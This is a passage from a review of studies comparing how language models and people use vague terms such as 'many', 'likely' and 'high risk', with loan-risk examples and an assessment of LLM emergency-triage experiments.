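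As the number of objects increased, people's ratings rose for "many" and "a lot of", fell for "few" and "a few", and fell more gently for "some". Size had a smaller effect. "Many" seemed slightly more accurate when the objects filled more of the picture or were large in real life. These factors, together with differences between participants and kinds of object, explained about half of the variation in the ratings. There were 20,300 ratings, but only about three for each combination of sentence and photograph, which is too few to tell how much of the remaining variation was disagreement between people and how much was each person's own uncertainty.

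Wong and colleagues tested five models that accept images, all small by current standards. They first asked, "How would you describe the amount of apples in the image?" and calculated the probability that each model would reply with each sentence. In a second test, the models rated each sentence from 0 to 100, as people had done. Finally, the researchers presented all six sentences as lettered options and compared the probabilities of the letters. The table shows the results for "many" on the two tests that used probabilities. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

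| Model | People's ratings and sentence probability | People's ratings and multiple choice | The model's own two results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Molmo | −0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| InstructBLIP | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.14 | not tested | not tested |

For "many", Molmo's sentence probabilities tended slightly in the opposite direction from human judgments, while its multiple-choice answers modestly resembled them. The two LLaVA models were more consistent across the two methods, but even their results were only moderately related.

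When asked for ratings, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP mostly failed to reply with a number. The great majority of the other three models' ratings were near 0 or 100, whereas people used the whole slider. These models also rated "some" as accurate however many objects there were, while human ratings for "some" declined as the count went up. Wong and colleagues suggest that the models treated "there are some apples" as meaning only that there are apples, which is a legitimate reading.

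When the researchers asked "How would you describe the image?" instead of asking about the amount, the LLaVA models' answers no longer resembled people's. The models favoured "a lot of" whatever the count. If the same thing happens with loan files, a model might use "high risk" sensibly when asked how risky an applicant is, but not when asked to summarise the application.

### Separating the count from the word

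In a 2024 experiment that Wong and colleagues discuss, researchers asked people and language models whether "many" balls are yellow when, for example, 234 out of 500 are. Stating the numbers ruled out miscounting, which could otherwise explain why a model describes sixty birds as "a few". On average, people began to say yes when about 44% of the balls were yellow. They began to accept "more than half" at about 55%, probably because they had to judge the proportion without a calculator.

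The researchers concluded that models matched people better on "more than half" than on "many". They had expected the opposite, since systems that learn from patterns of word use ought to be good at words whose meaning depends on usage. The three GPT models fit the conclusion, with average cut-offs about 7 percentage points from people's for "more than half" and 16 for "many". However, the average cut-offs for the instruction-trained open models were 31 points from people's for "more than half" and 16 for "many", so the finding depends on how one groups the models.

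People and models differed more clearly when the total number of balls changed. People's cut-off for "many" stayed at roughly the same percentage whether there were 10 balls or 1,000, but in most of the models that percentage fell as the total grew. These models seem to have applied "many" partly according to the absolute number. If so, they could count 250 defaults among 1,000 borrowers as "many" but not 25 among 100, although the default rate is 25% in both groups.

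Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, also used images but checked what respondents had seen. Each image contained 100 black squares and white circles. Respondents chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares, and also estimated the proportion of squares. The researchers could then compare each word with the respondent's own estimate, to tell whether someone had misjudged the picture or used the word differently. Similarly, a clerk might misread a credit file or mean something else by "high risk". The study tested 240 people, 40 for each of six languages, and five models.

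Two of the models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, were trained to reason at length before answering, and they estimated the proportion of squares nearly as well as people did. The other three, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2, tended to underestimate the proportion when it was above half. Even after the researchers accounted for these estimates, all five models used the words differently from people.

People most often chose "most" when they thought that 91% to 100% of the objects were squares. The two reasoning models most often chose it for proportions between 51% and 70%. Both patterns are compatible with "most" meaning "more than half", because participants had to select a single word. Someone who picks "many" at 60% and "most" at 95% may still think "most" is true at 60%. GPT-4o's answers are harder to reconcile with that meaning, because it sometimes used "most" for proportions below half.

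The models also used "many" for a narrower range of percentages. The middle half of people's uses fell between 40% and 80% (the paper elsewhere implies a somewhat narrower range), compared with 30% to 50% for the reasoning models. Montero and colleagues ran each model forty times in each language to match the forty human participants. But forty runs of one model are more like one person answering forty times than forty people answering once, so we should expect a narrower range whether or not the model shares the human meaning of the word. The models' range was also lower, which is better evidence of a difference because repeated runs don't explain it.

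### From "slightly" to a number

Language models increasingly carry out instructions, and an instruction such as "slightly increase the budget" requires them to choose an exact number. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose such numbers for an invented workplace where staff divided their time among three tasks. In the simplest condition, Tabach told the model that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, or "moderately", "substantially", "drastically" or one of six other words. The model then set the percentage of time for innovation. Tabach ran each version of the instruction 30 times at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 6,620 runs.

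With randomness at its lowest setting, the ten words produced only five different median percentages. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" led to 50% in every run. "Moderately" led to a median of 45%, lower than for those supposedly weaker words. "Drastically" and "dramatically" led to a median of 70%. Tabach suggests that the model may have taken "moderately" as advice to show restraint.

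When Tabach told the model how much time the architects already spent on innovation, the starting figure usually mattered more than the word. When that figure was 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to allocations about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. When it was 75%, all ten words led to the same median, 80%. When it was 89%, the model often made no change. It refused every request to increase innovation "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", usually with the explanation that the allocations had to add up to 100%. It also refused 29 of the 30 requests to increase innovation "dramatically", but carried out 28 of the 30 requests to increase it "drastically".

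The model did not attach a fixed quantity to each word, but people don't either. A manager asked to increase an allocation of 89% "substantially" might also point out that there is little room left. The different treatment of "dramatically" and "drastically" looks stranger, because most speakers would regard the words as near-synonyms. Without human answers to the same instructions, we can't tell which of these patterns are peculiar to the model. Tabach acknowledges this and plans a survey. Tabach also relied on personal judgement to order the ten words from weakest to strongest, and this assumed order may partly explain why "moderately" sometimes falls below "slightly".

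The experiment didn't include an instruction with no degree word, such as "spend more time on innovation". The model may therefore have chosen 50% for any mild request for more, in which case the four weakest words had no effect. Tabach tested only increases and only one model, so the findings don't show how models interpret words such as "slightly" in general, or how a model decides whether a description like "high risk" is true. They do show that a model can respond to the broad strength of a word but not to finer distinctions that its user may have intended.

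### One model, three curves

A yes-or-no question, a rating and a probability can give different application curves for the same model because they measure different things. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then selects one. Suppose a model is given the file of the applicant with a 25% chance of default and asked whether the applicant is high risk, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" a probability of 0.45. The model will answer "yes" every time if the software always selects the most probable token, but in only about 55 of every 100 runs if the software selects at random in proportion to the probabilities.

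Giving a rating is a different task, in which the model must choose among numbers. The figures in this table are invented, with the ratings clustered at the extremes as they were in VAQUUM.

| Chance of default | Probability of "yes" | Most probable answer | Rating for "high risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| 20% | 0.45 | No | 0 |
| 25% | 0.55 | Yes | 5 |
| 30% | 0.70 | Yes | 95 |
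| 35% | 0.85 | Yes | 100 |

The model's probabilities rise gradually, its printed answers change abruptly between 20% and 25%, and its ratings jump between 25% and 30%. Depending on the measure used, a researcher could truthfully report that the model has a borderline region, that it has none, or that its cut-off is higher than its printed answers imply.

Wong and colleagues attribute the gap between probabilities and ratings partly to training. A model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to follow instructions. Assigning a probability to a sentence uses a skill learned in the first stage, while rating a sentence depends more on the second. The second stage can also make a model's probabilities less reliable.

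The probability a model gives a sentence is a poor guide to whether the model treats it as true, because that probability depends on how common the wording is and falls when there are other good ways to say the same thing. A model might give "the applicant is high risk" a low probability because bankers more often write "the applicant is likely to default". *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2023) explicitly assumes that how a model ranks possible next words measures its understanding. It found accuracies of only 50% to 60% and concluded that models are bad at understanding words such as "most" and "few". The low accuracies could also mean that such rankings are a bad test of understanding.

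Restricting the model to "yes" and "no" largely avoids competition between different wordings of the same answer. The relative probability of "yes" also distinguishes cases that get the same printed answer. A model may call two applicants "high risk" when that probability is 0.55 for one and 0.99 for the other. If the file states each applicant's chance of default, the difference can't come from doubt about that chance. It more likely concerns the meaning of "high risk", although noise could also produce it.

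The printed answers are arguably the best evidence of meaning, because they are the model's actual uses of the word. They are also all that a loan officer normally sees. The most relevant curve therefore shows how often the model prints "high risk" at each chance of default, under the bank's instructions and settings. Ratings are weaker evidence because they require the model to judge a sentence. People can use a word competently and still be bad at such judgements, as the interviewees in Cambridge were when they tried to explain their own figures for a high risk.

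Some disagreement between the curves is compatible with a shared meaning. Psychiatrists' judgements of the same patients changed with the answer scale, and nobody concluded that they had changed what they meant by "risk". A model whose curves all rise with the chance of default but have midpoints at 22%, 25% and 28% resembles a speaker with an unsettled boundary. Molmo's results for "many" are a more serious problem, because one measure tended to rise with people's ratings while the other tended to fall. No single meaning of "many" explains both, and agreement with people on one measure gives little reason to expect it on the other.

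## Experiments on language models with words for probability

"Likely" and "possible" are closer to "high risk" than "many" or "young" are, because they too describe the chance that something will happen. They are also easier to test, since people can answer in percentages. Researchers can tell both people and a language model that an applicant is "unlikely to default" and ask each what chance of default the phrase suggests.

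### What people mean by "likely", "unlikely" and "possible"

Intelligence analysts studied words for probability early because their reports depend on them. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, credit Sherman Kent of the Central Intelligence Agency with the first systematic study, which matched common phrases to ranges of probability. A more recent survey of 123 people produced largely similar figures.

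Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several older studies into a table of average human readings for 115 phrases, including these:

| Phrase | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92.0% |
| Very likely | 85.3% |
| Likely | 65.5% |
| Possible | 46.4% |
| Unlikely | 19.8% |
| Very unlikely | 11.6% |

The decimals suggest more precision than the data support. In one of the older studies, the middle half of answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. Duan and colleagues also had to convert different kinds of answers to a single scale. Their table lists "absolutely certain" at 92.0%, below "certain" at 96.2%, probably because the two figures come from different studies.

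The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 85%, not 100%, so "unlikely to default" and "likely to repay" don't mean the same thing. The first implies about a 20% chance of default, and the second about 35%. Our applicant, at 25%, falls between the two.

"Possible" is the hardest of these words to match to a number. In 1990 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz reviewed 20 studies and found that people split into two groups, one reading "possible" as close to 0% and the other as close to 50%. The average was about 37%, but hardly anyone may use the word that way. For example, if three-quarters of people meant 50% and the rest meant 0%, the average would be 37.5%.

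### Two studies of GPT-4 with different results

Tang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three other models on 17 phrases. They put each phrase into short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked the models for the probability of the event described. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from those of the 123 people in the survey for 11 phrases, and GPT-4's did for 12. GPT-4's answers agreed with people's for "almost certain" and "about even", but its median was 15 percentage points from theirs for "likely" and 10 points for "unlikely".

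Those figures come from a preprint. The later version in the journal *npj Complexity* reports significant differences for 13 of the 17 phrases, according to Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, an article from the researchers' own institute. *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance when a human reader takes the word to mean about 65%.

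In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem, Kelly and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model, GPT-4. They gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable Maria thinks it is. The sentences used 14 different phrases like "likely", and GPT-4's average answer for a phrase was typically within 5 points of the human average.

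Belem and colleagues also calculated how often an answer matched that of a randomly chosen person, with answers in steps of 5 points. GPT-4's answers matched 24.4% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a typical person's. Seven of the ten models scored higher than the typical person. However, a model that always gave the most popular answer would get the maximum score, 27.6%, without showing any of the disagreement found among people. Most of the models did bunch their answers around a few values.

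Both studies tested GPT-4 with its randomness set to the minimum, so the wording of their questions is a better explanation for their disagreement about it than the choice of model. Tang and colleagues asked what the model itself thought, often about familiar matters such as whether a museum gets crowded on weekends. A person told that this is "likely" could sensibly give their own estimate as 80% while thinking the speaker meant 65%. Belem and colleagues asked only for the speaker's opinion, about facts that nobody else could know. They also put the same questions to people and models, whereas Tang and colleagues took their human answers from an existing survey.

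The two conclusions are also more compatible than they sound. A statistically significant difference can be small. GPT-3.5's median for "probable", for example, was significantly different from people's but only 5 points away. A model can therefore differ detectably from the human average and still be closer to it than most individuals are.

### Newer models and words without a sentence

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave the models a single word or phrase, such as "unlikely", without a surrounding sentence, and asked for the probability of an event described that way, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times for each of eleven phrases, and the researchers compared the results with Mosteller and Youtz's averages.

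The models' average answers put the phrases in the same order as people's, and were almost exactly the same as people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other phrases they tended to be somewhat higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. This gap depends partly on the human baseline, and would shrink to about 5 points against the average in Duan and colleagues' table. The models may agree with the people who take "possible" to mean about an even chance.

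Petridis and colleagues write in their abstract that models especially overrate negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for this is weak. The models' estimates exceeded people's by about 2 points more for negative words than for positive ones. This difference could easily be chance, and it was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues themselves call it suggestive. There is better evidence that models give higher estimates than people overall, although the human figures are more than thirty years old and people's usage may have changed.

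Asking for explanations made most models' answers more uniform but no closer to people's. It also produced some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90% chance after reversing the scale. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a 1% chance because it had estimated how often the text of the question would occur. Researchers need to check for such answers before comparing averages, because they come from a misreading of the task rather than an unusual meaning of the word.

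### From a number to a word and back

A bank's software turns a number into a label, and a loan officer turns the label back into a rough idea of the odds. Petridis and colleagues tested a similar two-way conversion within each model. They gave the model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase, then gave it that phrase in a separate query and asked for a number. If a model turned 25 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 20, its error would be 5 points.

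The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.0 for Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B did worse than a model that always answered 50, which would have an average error of 25.

Some error is unavoidable, because a model with a small vocabulary can't distinguish every number. If a model converts its phrases back into only k different values, the smallest possible average error is 25/k. GPT-5.4 returned nine values, so its minimum error was 2.8 points, and its actual error was 5.0. Most of the larger models therefore use these words fairly consistently, but they may still use them differently from people. A model that turned 40 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" back into 40 would have no error, yet it would mislead almost every reader.

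Tang and colleagues tested the first half of this process with GPT-4. In one question, they listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked how likely the next was to be below 99, giving five options from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". Twelve of the 20 heights were below 99, so "likely" or "maybe" would be reasonable. GPT-4 did better than chance on all their measures of consistency. It did almost perfectly on one, which checked that its choice never moved in the wrong direction as the event became more probable, but only because it kept choosing the same phrase.

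A test of "high risk" based on Fine's penumbral connections would have the same flaw. A model that called every applicant high risk would pass, because it would never give a safer applicant a worse label than a riskier one.

### How often a model's "very likely" is right

Duan and colleagues report the most striking figures. Their values for GPT-4o are 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.000 for "likely", compared with 0.853 and 0.655 for people, and they conclude that the model and people are badly misaligned. But when Belem and colleagues asked GPT-4o to interpret probability phrases, its averages were typically within 6 points of people's.

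The studies measured different things. Duan and colleagues told GPT-4o to include phrases from a list in its answers to science questions, checked whether each answer was correct, and calculated the value for each phrase that best predicted correctness. These values are closer to a record of how often GPT-4o was right when it used a phrase than to an interpretation of the phrase. If a weather forecaster is right only 35% of the time when she says "very likely", we conclude that she is overconfident, not that she means 35%.

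The values are doubtful even as a track record. The calculation used 300 questions from each test, so there was little data on rarer phrases. To compensate, it moved the values of similar phrases closer together, but it measured similarity by shared sequences of letters, apparently three letters long. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of the six different sequences in the two words, so the method treats these opposites as similar. The published values also run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, so the researchers may have rescaled them. If they did, 0.000 means only that "likely" had the lowest value of the eleven phrases listed.

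Another result supports the view that models and people partly share the use of these phrases. When GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3.1's phrases were scored with the human averages, the scores predicted correct answers better than chance in every combination of model and test but one of the eight, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. Both models therefore tended to use more confident phrases when they were right.

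### When a model has its own view of the case

In their second experiment, Belem and colleagues replaced the statements about Maria's boss's pets with 60 statements of general knowledge. Half were true, such as that Mercury is the nearest planet to the sun, and half were false, such as that Mars is. The question was still how probable the speaker thought each statement was, so whether it was true should not have mattered much.

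The six models that had agreed best with people gave answers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. For "possible", the difference reached 49.5 points. The 89 people in this experiment showed a much smaller effect. In another test with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models again gave significantly lower answers for false ones, by between 6 and 17 points.

The same thing can happen when a model summarises a text. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". One finding was that human activity is the main cause of climate change, and the other was that early vaccination makes autism more likely. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the first, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" for the second. The difference came from ChatGPT, not the passages, though a cautious headline about vaccines may be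 better for the public.

Some influence of this kind is reasonable. Most people know that Mars isn't the nearest planet to the sun, so a listener might guess that a speaker who says this is "possible" doesn't think it very likely. "Possible" leaves the most room for such guesses, and the effect was far larger for it than for "uncertain". But people had the same reason to guess, and the effect on their answers was much smaller, which suggests that the models were partly giving their own estimates instead of the speaker's.

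The finding matters for labels such as "high risk" because language models may have to interpret labels assigned by another system. Suppose a bank's scoring system gives two applicants each a 25% chance of default and labels both "high risk", and a language model then summarises their files. One is a surgeon with savings, whom the model would have judged safe without the label, and the other is a self-employed builder, whom it would have judged risky. If the model treats the label as ChatGPT treated "probable", it may write that the surgeon carries "some risk" and the builder "serious risk". The loan officer would then think the scoring system had rated them differently. Including the score in each summary would show her that both applicants had the same score.

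None of these experiments tested that situation, and Belem and colleagues' models date from 2024. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models, but they presented each word on its own, with no statement for a model to agree or disagree with, so their results don't show whether the problem has gone away.

### From "likely" to "high risk"

A model could match people on every one of these phrases and still use "high risk" differently. In Duan and colleagues' table, the average reading of "fairly unlikely" is 25%, so our applicant is fairly unlikely to default. The first lender still labels the applicant "high risk" without contradiction, because "unlikely" describes roughly how big the probability is, while "high risk" also means that it is big enough to matter for some purpose.

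The same table gives an average of 81% for "high chance", though from only 27 ratings, so the word "high" does not explain the difference by itself. The court staff and mental health professionals in the earlier surveys gave lower figures for "high risk", perhaps partly because "risk" implies possible harm, which people may worry about even when it is unlikely.

The meaning of "likely" also depends partly on context. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's readings of probability words changed with the base rate and seriousness of the event. To avoid these effects, they wrote neutral statements about strangers' pets and flight times. These statements suited a study of the words themselves but left out what matters most for "high risk". No experiment required a model to judge how bad a default would be, who would bear the loss or what decision depended on the answer.

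A direct test would give models and professionals the same cases and compare when each used the label "high risk". A brief search found no such study. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) comes fairly close. In it, security professionals and five models rated the same questions. The professionals gave higher risk ratings than the models on average, and senior and specialist staff gave the highest. But the ratings were numbers, so they don't show where a model would start to use the label "high risk". A model's lower number may reflect a lower estimate of the danger or a different use of the scale.

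*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) does use the label "high risk", but it tests whether models trained on labelled calls can reproduce the labels on new calls. A model working from English translations found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged 6 of the 42 others. A model working from the Arabic found 12 and wrongly flagged 3. With only 18 high-risk calls, the difference could be due to chance.

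These models resemble the version of SmartCredit that learned from human assessors. Their success shows that a model can learn to apply "high risk" to many of the calls already labeled that way. It doesn't show how a model would use the phrase if it had learned it only from ordinary text, as is usually the case when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot whether a caller, patient or borrower is high risk.

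## Triage studies: models and clinicians judging urgency

Many times a day, emergency nurses follow a written procedure to decide whether a patient is "high-risk". They do this during triage, when they sort arriving patients by how urgently they need care. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

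### The four decisions in the Emergency Severity Index

A nurse using the ESI works through four questions in order:

- **A.** Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
- **B.** Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or in severe pain or distress? Any of these makes the patient level 2.
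- **C.** How many types of resources will the patient need? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, but a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets and splints don't count.
- **D.** Are the vital signs worrying? For an adult, this means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

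The Emergency Nurses Association defines a high-risk patient as one "whose condition could easily deteriorate" or whose symptoms suggest a condition that needs time-sensitive treatment. The definition gives no probability, and "easily" is as vague as "high". Most of the guidance consists of examples, such as chest pain that might come from the heart, signs of a stroke, or fever in a patient on chemotherapy. A few have exact limits, including a fall of 20 feet or more and a temperature above 38°C in a baby under a month old. For anything else, nurses have to judge how closely the patient resembles the examples.

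The examples also include patients who are high-risk for reasons other than the chance of getting worse. A health worker who has just had a needle-stick injury counts because preventive treatment has to start soon, and a survivor of sexual assault counts even without serious physical injuries. A language model that applied "high-risk" only to patients likely to deteriorate would therefore misapply the term in some cases, however well it predicted deterioration.

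The Emergency Nurses Association dropped two questions from decision B in the current edition of its handbook, partly because nurses in crowded departments had been choosing levels according to how many beds were free. It wants the level to reflect the patient's current risk, not the state of the department. On Graff's theory, a shortage of beds could change which patients are high-risk, because it changes what matters to the staff. In the handbook, however, "high-risk" describes the patient, and who gets the next bed is a separate decision.

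### Agreement among trained nurses

In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) gave 30 written cases from an earlier edition of the handbook to 69 trained nurses in four Swiss hospitals. The nurses could consult a printed copy of the procedure. Their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Aspects of triage for infants* cites a similar figure, 0.77, for children at five sites.

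Yet the nurses chose the handbook's level only 59.6% of the time. Of their ratings, 26.8% were not urgent enough and 13.6% were too urgent. On the six level 2 cases, which test decision B, they were right 47.8% of the time, and nearly all their wrong ratings were not urgent enough. Only seven of the 69 nurses gave the right level to a baby with a fever.

The nurses tended to make the same mistakes, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong. The cases also ranged from patients close to death to patients who needed no tests or procedures, and alpha gives less weight to small disagreements than to large ones. A high overall alpha therefore doesn't establish that nurses agree about where "high-risk" begins.

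If the handbook classes a feverish baby as high-risk but most nurses don't, it is unclear whose usage a classifier should match. As with the probation officer and her court's manual, whether the nurses made a mistake or meant something narrower by "high-risk" depends on whether they would accept the handbook's correction. Jordi and colleagues didn't ask them. They suggest that written cases may not be the best way to test triage skills, which in practice include looking at the patient.

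### Language models on emergency cases

*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, an early test on 37 emergency patients, found that ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice for 41% of them and ChatGPT 4.0 for 22%. Researchers have since tested much newer models, often on a simpler scale than the Emergency Severity Index (ESI).

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied the patient's race, sex and circumstances to produce 960 prompts. The chatbot had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, on a scale like alpha's).

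The chatbot gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%) and too urgent in 83 of 128 responses to cases where the patient could stay at home (64.8%). The 64 emergency responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, the chatbot's advice was always urgent enough.

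The physicians also marked half the cases as ones where either of two neighbouring levels was reasonable, which makes them close to borderline cases in this report's sense. When the choice was between the emergency department now and a doctor within 48 hours, the chatbot chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. No single one of these answers is wrong, but the pattern suggests that the chatbot's cut-off for an emergency is towards the upper end of what these physicians would accept. Remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" changed the advice significantly only in these cases. This is compatible with the meaning of a vague word, since context can settle a borderline case but shouldn't change a clear one.

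In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording of the case and whether the model had to answer with a letter or could reply freely. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then matched each free reply to one of the four levels.

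| Wording and type of answer | Acceptable level, all cases | Not urgent enough, emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style, free reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The last row nearly matches the chatbot's 51.6%, but the replies were more careful than that figure suggests. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The scoring models classified this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". About 60% of all free replies in the patient's style made more urgent care depend on something the model didn't know. A nurse with the same doubts would ask a question or take a measurement, but a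 single-letter answer, like a bank's label, doesn't show such doubts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the models' advice from a change in how it was scored.

Newer models still make some errors on urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared the urgency levels in three models' answers to respiratory questions, 150 answers per model, with levels fixed in advance. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For the 50 answers per model to high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

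### One asthma patient and two ways to be wrong

One of the emergency cases in the ChatGPT Health study is a 36-year-old man with asthma. He is wheezing after using his rescue inhaler four times, his oxygen saturation is 93% to 94%, and his blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. The three physicians would send him to the emergency department now. In 13 of 16 responses, the chatbot told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a man who could still speak in full sentences.

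He needs no immediate lifesaving intervention, and his oxygen level is just above the ESI's 92% limit, so his ESI level depends on whether the nurse judges his situation "high-risk", a vague predicate. If so, he is level 2. If not, he will probably be level 3, because medication through a nebuliser and blood tests count as two resources.

Suppose that he has a 2% chance of dying if he goes home, and that the doctors send anyone above 1% to the emergency department, the cost-based cut-off from the earlier example. Two models could give the same wrong advice for different reasons:

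| | Estimated chance of death | Cut-off | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2% | 1% | Emergency department now |
| Model that misjudges the danger | 0.5% | 1% | Doctor within 48 hours |
| Model with a higher cut-off | 2% | 3% | Doctor within 48 hours |

The model that estimates 0.5% uses the doctors' standard but underestimates the patient's risk. The other model estimates his risk correctly, but its 3% cut-off for an emergency is higher than the doctors'. More medical knowledge would help only the first model. Correct advice can also hide both faults, because a model that estimated 0.5% and acted above 0.25% would send him to hospital, as the doctors do.

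The chatbot's explanations hint at which mistake it made. It described the raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". This looks like a high cut-off, since the response identified the warning sign but treated it as insufficient without proof. But a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues also had the chatbot state its confidence, but confidence in a recommendation is not an estimate of danger. Both models in the table could be 90% sure that "within 48 hours" is the right advice.

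### Asking for a probability as well as a decision

Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty, separates an observer's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting one of them. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) applies it to a model that labels damaged buildings as unsafe. If a test set contains many unsafe buildings, a model can score better by labelling more buildings unsafe, even if it has become no better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones.

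To separate the two in triage, researchers can ask a model for the probability of danger as well as for its decision. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this with the ChatGPT Health cases in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They tested six models, each at three settings for how much it reasons before answering. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then looked for the single cut-off that best explained each model's recommendations, given its own probabilities.

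By the earlier formula, a cut-off of t implies that a missed emergency counts as (1 − t)/t times as bad as an unnecessary referral. In the asthma example, this ratio is about 32 for the model, whose cut-off is 3%, and 99 for the doctors.

The models ranked the patients well. In the main analysis, they gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher emergency probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. Their decisions about where to send patients varied more. Without instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 sent 94% to 100% of the emergencies to the emergency department, along with 12% to 28% of the other patients. ChatGPT Health had sent about 48% of emergencies and 10% of other patients. The relative weights inferred from the decisions differed between models and between settings of the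 same model, so there was no single cut-off for "emergency".

Yamin and colleagues also told the models how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, and GPT-5-mini hardly changed with little or no reasoning. A hospital can therefore often move a model's cut-off by stating its priorities, but it has to check that the model has followed them.

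They conclude that much of the chatbot's under-triage came from an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals. Their results suggest that misjudged danger may have played a larger part than this implies. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still get the probabilities wrong. If it halved every probability, the ranking would stay the same, but with the doctors' cut-off it would send too few patients to hospital. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. The default cost ratios inferred from the models' own probabilities also all favoured safety, including those for GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health. If the chatbot had the same priorities, low estimates of danger would explain its missed emergencies better than a high cut-off would. Whether it did is unclear, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions and the version tested is no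 longer available.

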